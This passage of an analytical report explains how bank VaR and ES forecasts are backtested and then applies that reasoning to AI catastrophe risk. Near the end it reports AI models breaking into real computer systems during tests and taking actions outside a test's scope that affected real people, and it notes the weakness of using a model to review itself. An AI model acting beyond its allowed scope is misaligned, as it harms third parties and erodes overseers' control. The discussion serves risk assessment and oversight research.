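where v is the VaR forecast. In the ten-day example, realised ES is 10 on each of the eight ordinary days, 30 on the day with a loss of 14, and 100 on the day with a loss of 28. The average is 21, so the forecast of 15 was too low by 6. Unlike Z, this gives the error in the same unit as the loss, which makes it easier for the bank to correct its model.

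Realised ES is lowest on average when v is the true VaR, and its average is then the true ES, by the minimum formula for ES. Acerbi and Székely say that a rigorous backtest of ES can't exist, because ES is not elicitable on its own, but that a good approximate one can. The result of the approximate test also depends on the error in the VaR forecast.

The approximation is good because a small error in VaR has a much smaller effect on realised ES. For normally distributed losses, a VaR forecast that is 10% too high or too low raises the average realised ES by only about 2%. The error is also always on the cautious side, because it can make an adequate ES forecast look too low but on average can't make an inadequate one look adequate. The main drawback is again storage, since the bank has to keep its daily forecast of the whole tail. A Bank of Italy team trying the method on the central bank's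 own portfolio told Risk.net that its feedback was "so far very positive".

### Comparing the bank with a standard method

All of these tests look for evidence that the bank's forecasts are wrong. Nolde and Ziegel show that many of them share a basic form: they take a quantity that should average zero if the forecast is right, and check whether its average over the test period is too far from zero. For VaR, the quantity is the expected exception rate on days without an exception, and that rate minus 1 on days with one. For ES, it is the gap between realised ES and the forecast.

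When forecasts are too high on some days and too low on others, their errors can still average out to zero, so Nolde and Ziegel distinguish forecasts that are right on average from forecasts that are right given everything known on the day. They also give a simulated example in which ranking methods by their results on an ordinary backtest produces an unreasonable order. A bank that only wants to pass the backtest has little reason to make its forecasts more accurate.

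A comparative backtest scores the bank's forecasts against those of a standard method. Suppose the standard method had forecast a VaR of 12 and an ES of 20 for the same ten days. On the joint score for VaR and ES, the bank's average penalty is 21/15 + ln 15 = 4.11 and the standard method's is 21/20 + ln 20 = 4.05, so the bank did slightly worse. To test whether such a difference could be due to chance, the supervisor divides the average daily difference in penalty by its standard error, but ten days is far too few for this test.

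The score also penalises excessive caution. A standard method that forecast an ES of 40 would have received a penalty of 4.21, worse than the bank's, even though it did not understate the risk. Penalising caution helps identify the most accurate forecaster, but supervisors mostly worry about forecasts that are too low.

Fissler and colleagues would replace ordinary backtests with comparative ones. Nolde and Ziegel would keep both, which seems more sensible because a bank could beat a poor standard method and still understate its risk. Before using comparative backtests, supervisors would also have to agree on a standard method that forecasts VaR and ES daily. Basel's standardised approach, the fallback for banks without an approved model, produces only a capital requirement.

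### ES sets the capital, and VaR decides who passes

The Basel Committee sets capital using ES at 97.5%, but its current standard doesn't use any of these ES tests. Supervisors still judge the bank-wide model by applying the three zones to exceptions from the one-day 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses, 97.5% ES and 99% VaR are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, and they differ substantially only when tails are heavier.

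Individual trading desks must also pass a backtest. A desk loses the use of its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The expected numbers are 2.5 and about 6, so the limits are lenient. A desk with five times the expected number of exceptions at 99% would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time, according to the Committee's error rates. A second test checks whether the profits and losses in the desk's risk model match those from the bank's main pricing systems. This can catch a model that leaves out an important source of risk, even in a year with few exceptions.

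The tested VaR covers one day, but the ES figure that sets the capital covers at least ten, and up to 120 for assets that are hard to sell. The ES also has to reflect the worst 12 months for the bank's current portfolio in a period going back at least to 2007. The Committee doesn't compare such long-horizon figures with actual results because banks change their positions too much over that time. A stressed ES also isn't a forecast for an ordinary year, so a year without losses near it would be little evidence of whether it is accurate. The backtest therefore checks the bank's one-day model, and supervisors have to assume that a model which passes will also give a reasonable ES over longer periods and in a crisis.

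Banks must also hold capital against the chance that companies whose bonds or shares they trade will default. They calculate this capital with a one-year VaR at 99.9%, which losses should exceed about once in a thousand years. The Committee's standard says that robust validation by ordinary backtesting "will not be possible", and tells banks to rely instead on stress tests, sensitivity analysis and scenarios, and not to limit these to past events.

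### Where the standard is in force

The Basel Committee can't make law, so each country has to adopt the standard itself. The Committee set a starting date of 1 January 2023, but several large jurisdictions have missed it by years. Japan adopted the market risk rules in March 2024, according to A-Team Insight.

In the European Union, the rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, after a postponement that the European Commission called the last possible one. Banks must keep using the existing rules until then (A&O Shearman, 2025). In June 2026, the Commission also adopted changes lasting up to three years to soften the effect on banks. The European Parliament and the Council were still examining these changes in August (European Banking Authority, 2026).

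Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028* reports that the Bank of England has moved its start date for the new rules to 1 January 2028. A&L Goodbody's *Temporary FRTB relief* (2026) says the United States is also expected to delay full implementation. The older American rule, in the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires banks to compare 250 days of trading losses with a one-day 99% VaR. At the end of 2026, Japanese banks are under the new standard and EU banks are weeks away from it, but British and American banks are not yet under it. The switch from VaR to ES is therefore much less complete than the 2019 standard suggests, though both the old and new rules use exception counting.

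### Betting against a forecast

Most backtests assume the supervisor looks at the results once, after a fixed number of days. A supervisor who checks every evening and acts on the first bad result will raise false alarms more often than the test's stated error rate implies. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) lists this limitation among the common drawbacks of earlier ES tests, along with restrictive assumptions about the losses and error rates that are only accurate for large samples.

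Wang and colleagues developed e-backtesting to avoid these problems, and *Management Science* published the method in 2026. It turns each day's loss into a number called an e-value:

X = max(0, L − v) / ((1 − α) × (e − v))

The numerator is the amount by which the loss exceeded the VaR forecast v. The denominator is the average of that amount if v and the ES forecast e are both correct. X therefore averages 1 when both forecasts are correct, and less than 1 when the VaR forecast is correct but the ES forecast is too high. When the ES forecast is too low, X averages more than 1, even if the VaR forecast is wrong.

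X can be understood as the payout on a $1 bet against the bank. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, stakes a share λ of this capital each day, and keeps the rest. The day's result multiplies the capital by

1 − λ + λX

In the ten-day example, the denominator is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so X is 18 for the loss of 28, 4 for the loss of 14, and zero on the other eight days. A gambler who started with $1 and staked 5% of their capital each day would lose 5% on each of those eight days, gain 15% on the day of the 14 loss, and gain 85% on the day of the 28 loss. They would finish with 0.95^8 × 1.15 × 1.85, or about $1.41.

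If the forecasts are adequate, the gambler cannot profit on average. The capital may still grow by luck, but by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten, however long the betting lasts. The capital is thus an e-process, a running total of evidence that a supervisor can check at any time without invalidating this limit. Wang and colleagues suggest treating $2, $5 and $10 as minor, substantial and strong evidence against the bank. The false alarm rates at these thresholds are at most 50%, 20% and 10%, and usually much lower.

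The supervisor must choose λ before seeing the day's loss. Staking everything would leave the gambler with nothing after the first ordinary day, while a very small stake would take years to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues choose the stake that would have made the capital grow fastest on past data. For VaR and ES, this is usually below 10%. They calculate it either from the past payouts or from payouts recalculated by applying today's forecasts to past losses. Their recommended method, GREM, splits the starting capital between these two approaches.

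A bank could try to exploit this by overstating its risk for a year and then understating it. If the supervisor set the stakes using the whole record, the year of overstated risk would keep them low long after the bank had changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest using only the last 250 or 500 days.

E-backtesting ES still depends on a VaR forecast. Wang and colleagues prove that no such e-value exists for ES alone, and they accept that a VaR forecast is unlikely to be exactly right. If losses are normally distributed and the 97.5% ES forecast is correct, a VaR forecast that is 10% too low raises the average e-value from 1 to about 1.09. One that is 10% too high raises it to about 1.22, because the e-value's denominator shrinks as the VaR forecast gets closer to the ES forecast. A bank can therefore fail the test because its VaR forecast was too cautious, and a growing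 e-process shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong but not which one.

The method also needs a lot of data to detect moderate errors. Wang and colleagues simulated 500 trading days 1,000 times. When the forecasts came from the true model, the capital reached $10 in only 0.5% of runs. When the forecaster wrongly assumed that daily shocks followed a normal distribution, it reached $10 in 88% of runs. But when the forecaster used the true model and understated ES by 10%, the capital reached $10 in only 3.6% of runs. A bank could therefore understate its ES by 10% for two years with little risk of a decisive rejection. The capital reached $2, an early warning, in about 36% of the runs with understated ES, but also in 12% of the runs with forecasts from the true model.

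### The NASDAQ test

Wang and colleagues then tested forecasts of ES at 97.5% for the NASDAQ Composite, an American share index, from January 2005 to December 2021. Three of the forecasts came from a standard time-series model that updates its estimate of volatility each day. They differed in the assumed shape of the daily shocks: normal, Student t, which has heavier tails, or skewed t, which also allows large losses to be more common than large gains. A fourth forecast added 10% to the skewed-t ES. The fifth, called empirical, simply used the losses of the previous 500 days. With the GREM method, the results were:

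| Forecast | Average ES, as a daily loss | Trading days to reach $2 | Trading days to reach $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.68% | 540 | 713 |
| Student t | 3.00% | 540 | 1,381 |
| Skewed t | 3.20% | 540 | 2,889 |
| Skewed t plus 10% | 3.52% | Never | Never |
| Empirical | 3.66% | 756 | 931 |

The evidence against the normal forecast became strong around November 2007, early in the financial crisis. The evidence against the skewed-t forecast became strong in about the middle of 2016. Only the forecast with the extra 10% had no strong evidence against it. Ruodu Wang, one of the method's developers, notes that even the skewed-t model, which many regard as strong for share prices, underestimated the risk.

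The empirical forecast was the highest on average, yet the evidence against it became strong around September 2008. It gave equal weight to each of the last 500 days, so it rose slowly as the crisis began and fell slowly afterwards. Forecasts that were too high in later years could not make up for those that were too low when the large losses came. Supervisors who compared only average forecasts would have thought this method the safest.

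Some of the rejections depend on the betting rule. The capital never reached $10 against the skewed-t forecast under the rule based on past payouts alone, or against the empirical forecast under the other rule alone. The most cautious forecast survived, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test doesn't penalise overstating risk. However, the corresponding forecast also survived when Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with a portfolio of 22 shares, while the normal, Student-t and skewed-t forecasts again failed.

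Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, removed the need for the bank's VaR forecast. They calculate the gambler's capital for every VaR path that a common type of time-series model could produce, and use only the lowest result. The supervisor therefore rejects the ES forecast only if the bets would have paid off whichever path was the true one. The method assumes that the true VaR follows a model of this type.

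On the NASDAQ data, this test took 541 days to reach $10 against the skewed-t forecast, while GREM took 2,590 days in Wang and Yu's rerun. The two methods also used different stakes and different amounts of earlier data, so dropping the VaR forecast may not explain the whole difference. The new test also raised a minor alarm against the most cautious forecast, reaching $2 but not $5.

Heavy tails slow the detection of errors much more than the choice between these methods does. Wang and Yu simulated 1,000 days of forecasts that understated ES by 10%. Their test reached $10 in 60% of runs when losses were normally distributed, but in only 9% when losses followed a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3. Even with the true VaR and model parameters, the 9% rose only to 14%.

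## How well the measures and tests worked at banks

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first detailed study of the VaR forecasts that large banks actually used. It covered daily trading results and 99% VaR forecasts from six large American banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Over the combined 3,640 trading days, correct forecasts would have produced about 36 exceptions, but the banks had only 16. Fourteen of these came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. Correct forecasts would have produced about four exceptions in those three months and about 33 in the rest of the period, when the banks had only two.

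Losses on exception days could be very large. At one bank, the losses on its three exception days exceeded the VaR by an average of almost six standard deviations of its daily results. That bank would still have stayed in Basel's green zone, as would all but one of the others, because each had no more than three exceptions in the whole period.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a rival forecast that used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its holdings. Its volatility estimate rose after large swings. Its VaR was lower than the bank's own on average at five of the six banks, and it had 43 exceptions, close to the correct number. In the 1998 crisis, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. The rival forecast still had 20 exceptions in those months, compared with 14 for the banks, although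 its total losses beyond VaR were similar. It offered about the same protection for less capital but, like the banks' models, was slow to adjust to the crisis.

### Why too few exceptions are also a failure

In Canada, the forecasts were even more cautious. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined data from 1999 to 2005 for the six largest commercial banks. It found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, where correct forecasts would have produced 74. It estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

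Two of these researchers, Wang and Deng, had described the method in an earlier student project, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (2006). The banks would not supply their data, so the researchers wrote software to read the daily figures off graphs in annual reports. They estimated that the Bank of Montreal lost money on only 28 of 1,268 days. It could have cut its VaR by 80% every day and still had only ten exceptions, against an expected 13.

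Too many exceptions mean that a bank holds too little capital for its risks. Too few make the forecasts much less useful as a warning, even though the bank is safer than the rules require. If the Bank of Montreal's losses had all been five times as large, it would still have had only ten exceptions, a count that would not have looked wrong. Excess capital also has a cost, and Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, called it an implicit penalty on firms with inaccurate risk management.

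Part of the excess caution arose because banks' trading results included fees and commissions, which are nearly always positive, while their VaR covered only changes in the value of what they held. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the overall exception rate rose to about 1%. But the three most cautious banks still had almost no exceptions, and the correction worsened the cluster of exceptions in 1998. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on results that included fees and trades made during the day, which can lead supervisors to accept a faulty model. Since 2013, Basel rules have required banks to leave fees out of the test.

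Some banks also calculated a separate VaR for each type of trading and added the results, which ignores diversification. US rules required any bank that combined separate VaRs to add them this way. Supervisors also penalised banks for too many exceptions but never for too few, so a bank that doubted its model had good reason to report a high VaR. In the American sample, the three most cautious banks had less modelling experience and generally less sophisticated models.

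### The exceptions of 2007 to 2009

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded their VaR, which on average was roughly twice what it should have been. After that date, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. The 10% rate is about 25 days a year, far into Basel's red zone.

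Over both periods together, the exception rate was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five banks, because the years of excess caution offset the failure in the crisis. Most of these models would therefore have passed a test of the long-run rate alone, but tests for clustering rejected all five.

The forecasts rose too slowly because the banks used an average of about three years of market data, so calm years kept VaR low after markets became turbulent. O'Brien and Szerszen found that exceptions from a volatility model like Berkowitz and O'Brien's did not cluster, although there were still too many. However, VaR at the three better-performing banks predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss better than the statistical models did, so the banks' knowledge of their own positions had some value.

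O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated ES from the banks' past results. Before the crisis, these estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR, but during the crisis they were too low. The ES estimates depended on the same volatility forecasts as the VaR estimates, so switching from VaR to ES did not solve the problem.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) has the largest sample, with 497 quarterly reports from 16 American, European and Canadian commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

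Unlike some other banks, five large Canadian banks had close to the expected number of exceptions in the crisis. Chen and Zheng (2010), in *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, counted 47 in 4,340 days, against an expected 43. The exceptions could still have been clustered, or one bank could have had too many while several cautious ones had few.

| Study | Banks and period | Exception rate, where 1% is correct |
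|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O’Brien | Six US banks, August to October 1998 | 3.6% |
| Berkowitz and O’Brien | The same banks on all other days | 0.06% |
| Pérignon and colleagues | Six Canadian banks, 1999–2005 | 0.03% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2002–2006 | 0.1% |
| Begley and colleagues | The same sample, 2007–2009 | 2.4% |
| O’Brien and Szerszen | Five US banks, from June 2007 | 2.7% to 10% |
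| Chen and Zheng | Five Canadian banks in the financial crisis | 1.1% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2010–2013 | 0.2% |

### Banks that were short of capital

Slow models explain much of this pattern, but banks also had a reason to report too little risk. A lower VaR reduces a bank's capital requirement, which helps most when the bank is short of capital. Begley and colleagues tested whether such banks under-reported risk by comparing each bank's equity at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during the quarter. A bank may take more risk when its equity is low, but if it reports that risk accurately, its VaR rises and losses still exceed VaR on only 1% of days.

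They found that when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the sample average. The comparison allows for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the increase was 4.35 exceptions. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the increase of 1.17 corresponds to a bank reporting a VaR about 20% too low.

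Bad models could have caused both the loss of equity and the exceptions, without any deliberate underreporting. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the border between Basel's green and amber zones. A bank has more to lose from another exception if it would put the bank in the amber zone than if the bank is already heading there. Banks on the amber side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 on the green side. But this test is weaker than the gap suggests, because only 24 observations were on the amber side and exceptions cluster even at honest banks whose models adjust slowly.

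Loans shared by several banks provide better evidence that incentives matter. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that among banks lending to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk, which differences between borrowers can't explain. Begley and colleagues also found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely at banks with low equity, which suggests that those banks used their freedom to choose the model's inputs.

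Backtests did little to deter under-reporting. Suppose losses are normally distributed and a bank reports 80% of its true VaR. Losses will then exceed the reported figure (an exception) on about 3.1% of days. If the bank does this for one quarter, it has about a 95% chance of four or fewer exceptions. Over a full year, that chance falls to about 10%, so the test usually detects under-reporting that lasts that long. But by then the bank may have found it easier to raise capital.

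The penalty is also small compared with the saving. Begley and colleagues report that supervisors at the time multiplied VaR by 3.00 for up to four exceptions, 3.40 for five, 3.75 for eight, 3.85 for nine and 4.00 for ten or more. A bank that reported 80% of its true VaR and had five exceptions would hold 0.8 × 3.40 = 2.72 times its true VaR, less than the 3.00 an honest bank would hold. It would hold more than the honest bank only if it had nine or more exceptions. The current multipliers rise in almost the same proportions. A bank in the amber zone also faces closer scrutiny, which may be the stronger deterrent.

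### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012, the JPMorgan Chase office that invested the bank's surplus deposits lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The press called the trades the "London Whale" because they were large enough to move the market. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how changing the VaR model helped the traders take more risk.

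In January 2012, the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank temporarily raised the limits and hurried through a new model for the office. On the new model's first day, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The bank did not follow a recommendation to cut the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million at the same time. By the end of March, the face value of the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion without another breach of the office's limit. On 6 April, the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million.

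The new model depended on staff entering data into spreadsheets by hand, and it contained a calculation error that probably halved its estimate of volatility. The bank's reviewers did only limited backtesting because the office lacked the data for more. The bank sent copies of emails about the change to its regulator, which asked no questions and learned about the trades from press reports in April. The bank went back to the old model in May.

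A backtest helped the case for the new model. Patrick Hagan, who designed it, argued that the old 95% VaR overstated risk because losses should have exceeded it on about five days in 100, but none had in the previous year. A correct 95% model has about a three-in-a-million chance of going 250 days without such a loss, so the old model was probably too cautious for that year. But this record came from a much smaller portfolio, so it was poor evidence of how much the office could lose after tripling the portfolio's size.

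JPMorgan's "VaR" was also closer to ES than its name suggests. According to the regulator's lead examiner at the bank, this type of VaR was the average loss on the worst 33 of the previous 264 days. For normally distributed losses, this average is almost equal to the 95% VaR. Averaging the tail losses gives little protection if the model underestimates volatility.

The bank did get a warning from another measure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress, at a 99% level. The estimate rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion for late February. A risk manager in the office dismissed the results as "garbage", and the traders made very large purchases in the second half of March. The estimate was very close to the final loss, but this does not prove that it was accurate. If the measure is right, a loss of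 that size should occur only about once in a century. The portfolio also kept growing after the estimate.

### Operational risk, where losses are rarer

The closest banking precedent for rare harm is operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, failed systems, human error and legal penalties. Most such losses are small, but a rogue trader or a large court settlement can cost billions. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks could use their own models to set capital for these losses, based on a one-year VaR at the 99.9% confidence level. A bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first started using its own model. It also had to use other banks' losses and experts' scenarios.

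Banks usually modelled how often losses occurred separately from how large they were. The total loss for a year is

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of losses, which varies from year to year, and each X is the size of one loss. A bank fitted one distribution to the yearly counts and another to the sizes. A computer then drew a number of losses for an imaginary year, drew a size for each, and added them up. After perhaps a million such years, the bank could read off the total that only one year in a thousand exceeded.

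The result depends heavily on the chosen distribution of loss sizes. Suppose a bank averages 25 losses a year above $1 million, so that it has 125 after five years. In a thousand years it would average 25,000 such losses, so the single loss it should exceed only once in that time is the size that one in 25,000 of them exceeds. With a Pareto tail of index 1.5, that size is 25,000^(1/1.5) times $1 million, or about $855 million.

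Suppose the bank instead fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount above $1 million follows a normal curve. It can match the first curve's median loss, about $1.6 million, and its 99th percentile, about $21.5 million. The once-in-a-thousand-years loss is then only about $245 million. The two curves are close up to the 99th percentile, and the bank would expect only one or two of its 125 losses to lie beyond that point. The bank could not tell from its data which curve was right, but the choice changes the estimated loss by a factor of 3.5.

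Choosing the Pareto distribution would still leave the loss estimate uncertain. With 125 losses and an estimated index of 1.5, the usual 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 1.24 to 1.76. An index of 1.24 implies a loss of about $3.6 billion, while an index of 1.76 implies about $310 million. Neslehová and colleagues discuss an analysis of data from 89 banks in which six of eight business lines had estimated tails so heavy that the mean would be infinite.

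Later losses couldn't settle the question in time either. Even if the chance of a loss above the bank's estimate were 1% a year, ten times what it should be, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such loss in five years. The bank could find more large losses in other banks' data, but it then had to decide whether a fraud at a bigger or worse-run bank was relevant to it.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

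In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw internal models for operational risk capital, and it confirmed the decision in December 2017. It said that the approach was inherently complex and that banks' methods varied too widely to compare their results. It also said that these differences had made banks' calculated capital needs vary more and had weakened confidence in their capital ratios. The Committee did not show that the models set capital too low, and past losses could hardly have shown whether they did.

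The replacement is a formula based on the size of a bank's business and, optionally, on its past losses. The first part is 12% of a measure of income and business volume up to €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over ten years. The bank multiplies the first part by

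ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ first part)^0.8)

where e is about 2.718. A bank with a measure of €10 billion has a first part of €1.47 billion. If it loses an average of €98 million a year, the loss component is also €1.47 billion, the multiplier is 1, and the bank must hold €1.47 billion. If its losses double, the requirement rises by only 24%, to about €1.82 billion. With no losses at all, it would be about €0.8 billion.

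National regulators may fix the multiplier at 1, as those in the European Union and Britain did. Two banks of the same size then hold the same capital even if one has far more fraud. This makes the requirement predictable and hard to manipulate, but a bank cannot lower its requirement by improving its controls.

That missing reward is the best argument for keeping models. A model can also include a new danger, such as a cyberattack on a shared supplier, before any bank has lost money from it, while the formula responds only to a bank's size and past losses. The Committee could have made banks' results easier to compare by prescribing common data and a common distribution of loss sizes, but the results would have been no more accurate, because someone would still have had to choose the tail without enough data to justify it. Banks can still use such models to compare their own risks and decide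 where to spend money on controls. The objection to using them to set capital is still that a bank free to choose between two equally plausible tails could cut its estimate by more than two-thirds.

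## What a record without catastrophes can show

Banks had too few large operational losses to tell which tail distribution was right. AI developers have even less data, because no AI system has yet caused mass deaths. That record is strong evidence that a company's risk is low only if a dangerous system would probably have caused a disaster by now.

### Three divided by the number of quiet years

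Suppose a system has a probability p of causing a disaster in any year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system-year is one system running for one year.

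| Independent system-years without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Supporting a claim that the risk is at most 1% therefore takes 300 system-years without a disaster, and supporting 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. The bound means that a system with a higher risk would have had at least one disaster by then in more than 95% of cases. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below the bound.

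A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence for choosing between two forecasts. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 95.1% if the risk is 1%. Five such years favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.046. If the two forecasts seemed equally credible at the start, the lower one should now be given a 51% chance of being right. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, while a single catastrophe would favour the higher one by 10 to 1.

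The absence of an event is stronger evidence when the event would probably have happened quickly. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. If a model able to do this had a 90% chance of producing such reports within a few months, their absence would be about ten times as likely if the model lacked the ability. A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence against a 1% yearly risk, because such a year would be 99% likely even at that level of risk.

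### Events that nobody noticed

A record includes only the events that someone noticed. If staff notice a share d of events, the upper bound rises to 3/(n × d), so a company that misses half of them needs twice as many years without a recorded event to reach the same bound.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a company can miss events. During security tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The search left out some tests that also had internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, in one of those tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481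 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

Even a perfect search of that size could not rule out a substantial risk. With no catastrophes in 481 million independent transcripts, the upper bound would be about 1 in 160 million per transcript. A company that produced a billion transcripts a year could have six catastrophes annually and still be within that bound. The search also relied on Claude to review Claude, so the reviewer could miss the same problems as the model it reviewed.

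A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this bias the anthropic shadow. Because of it, humanity's survival to date is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than an equally long record without smaller disasters would be about the risk of those disasters.

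### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand systems

Suppose a thousand firms use the same AI model for a year without a disaster. If each firm's risk comes from separate causes, this counts as 1,000 system-years, and the upper bound is 0.3%. But if the danger is a flaw in the model that would strike every firm at once, the year is a single observation, and the upper bound is 95%.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth:

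n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 1%, a thousand copies are worth about 91 independent systems, and even a billion copies would be worth no more than 100. The formula is only a rough guide for rare disasters, since nobody can measure the correlation between events that have never happened.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the model's true rate in this test is probably between about 11% and 35%. Thousands more runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how often Anthropic's training produces models that behave this way,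 because every run would test the same model.

Successive models are different systems, not repeated trials of one system. If a company's past models couldn't help anyone design a pathogen, their clean record provides almost no evidence about a new model that can. A developer that releases several models a year may never collect a full year of evidence about its current model.

### Betting against a forecast of a rare disaster

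The e-process used for bank forecasts, in which a gambler bets against the forecaster, also works for rare disasters. Suppose a company forecasts that its model's yearly death toll has a 99% VaR of zero and a 99% ES of 100. Both figures would be correct if, for example, the model had a 0.1% chance per year of killing 1,000 people. A $1 bet against these forecasts pays $1 for each death.

A gambler starts with $1, stakes 5% of their current capital each year, and loses the stake in every quiet year. After ten quiet years, the gambler has $0.95^10, or about $0.60. If a disaster then kills 1,000 people, the gambler's capital grows by a factor of 0.95 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.95, to about $30. That is well above the $10 that counts as strong evidence against a forecast. If the company's forecast were correct, the chance of the capital ever reaching $30 would be at most 1 in 30.

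The test can therefore refute the forecast, but only after 1,000 people have died. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1% a year, ten times the company's forecast. The bet would then be very favourable, and the gambler's capital would average about $41 after ten years. But all of the profit would come from the few cases in which a disaster brings an enormous payout. In 90% of cases there would be no disaster in those ten years, and the gambler would have $0.60.

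The test can't confirm the forecast either. Ten quiet years would have reduced the capital to $0.60 whether the company had forecast an ES of 100 deaths or of 1. To find evidence that the risk is low, a supervisor has to bet against the claim that the yearly risk is at least 1%. A fair $1 bet on a quiet year would then pay at most 1/0.99, or about $1.01. Even staking everything each year, the supervisor would need 299 quiet years to turn $1 into $20, which is close to the 300 system-years in the table.

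### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when software began to control flight. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to support it. That would take one test computer 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers running at once 34 years. If engineers changed the program to fix a fault, they would have to start the test again.

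The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli stated their conclusion in the title of their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates. But in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that showing independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as showing the reliability directly. A developer that uses one AI model to check another has the same difficulty showing that the two fail independently.

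Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a quiet record should lead an assessor to believe. Suppose the assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t years without a failure, the chance of s more is

t / (t + s)

Ten quiet years therefore give only an even chance of ten more. It takes 99 quiet years to reach a 99% chance that the next year will be quiet. The 99 years are fewer than the 300 in the table because this calculation averages over the possible risks, while the table gives an upper bound.

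An assessor who is much more confident than this after a short record must have other reasons, such as knowledge of how the engineers designed and checked the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the same point about AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that crash-free tests are only part of the argument for their safety. They think many AI safety cases rely too heavily on developers looking for problems just before release and finding none.

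### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

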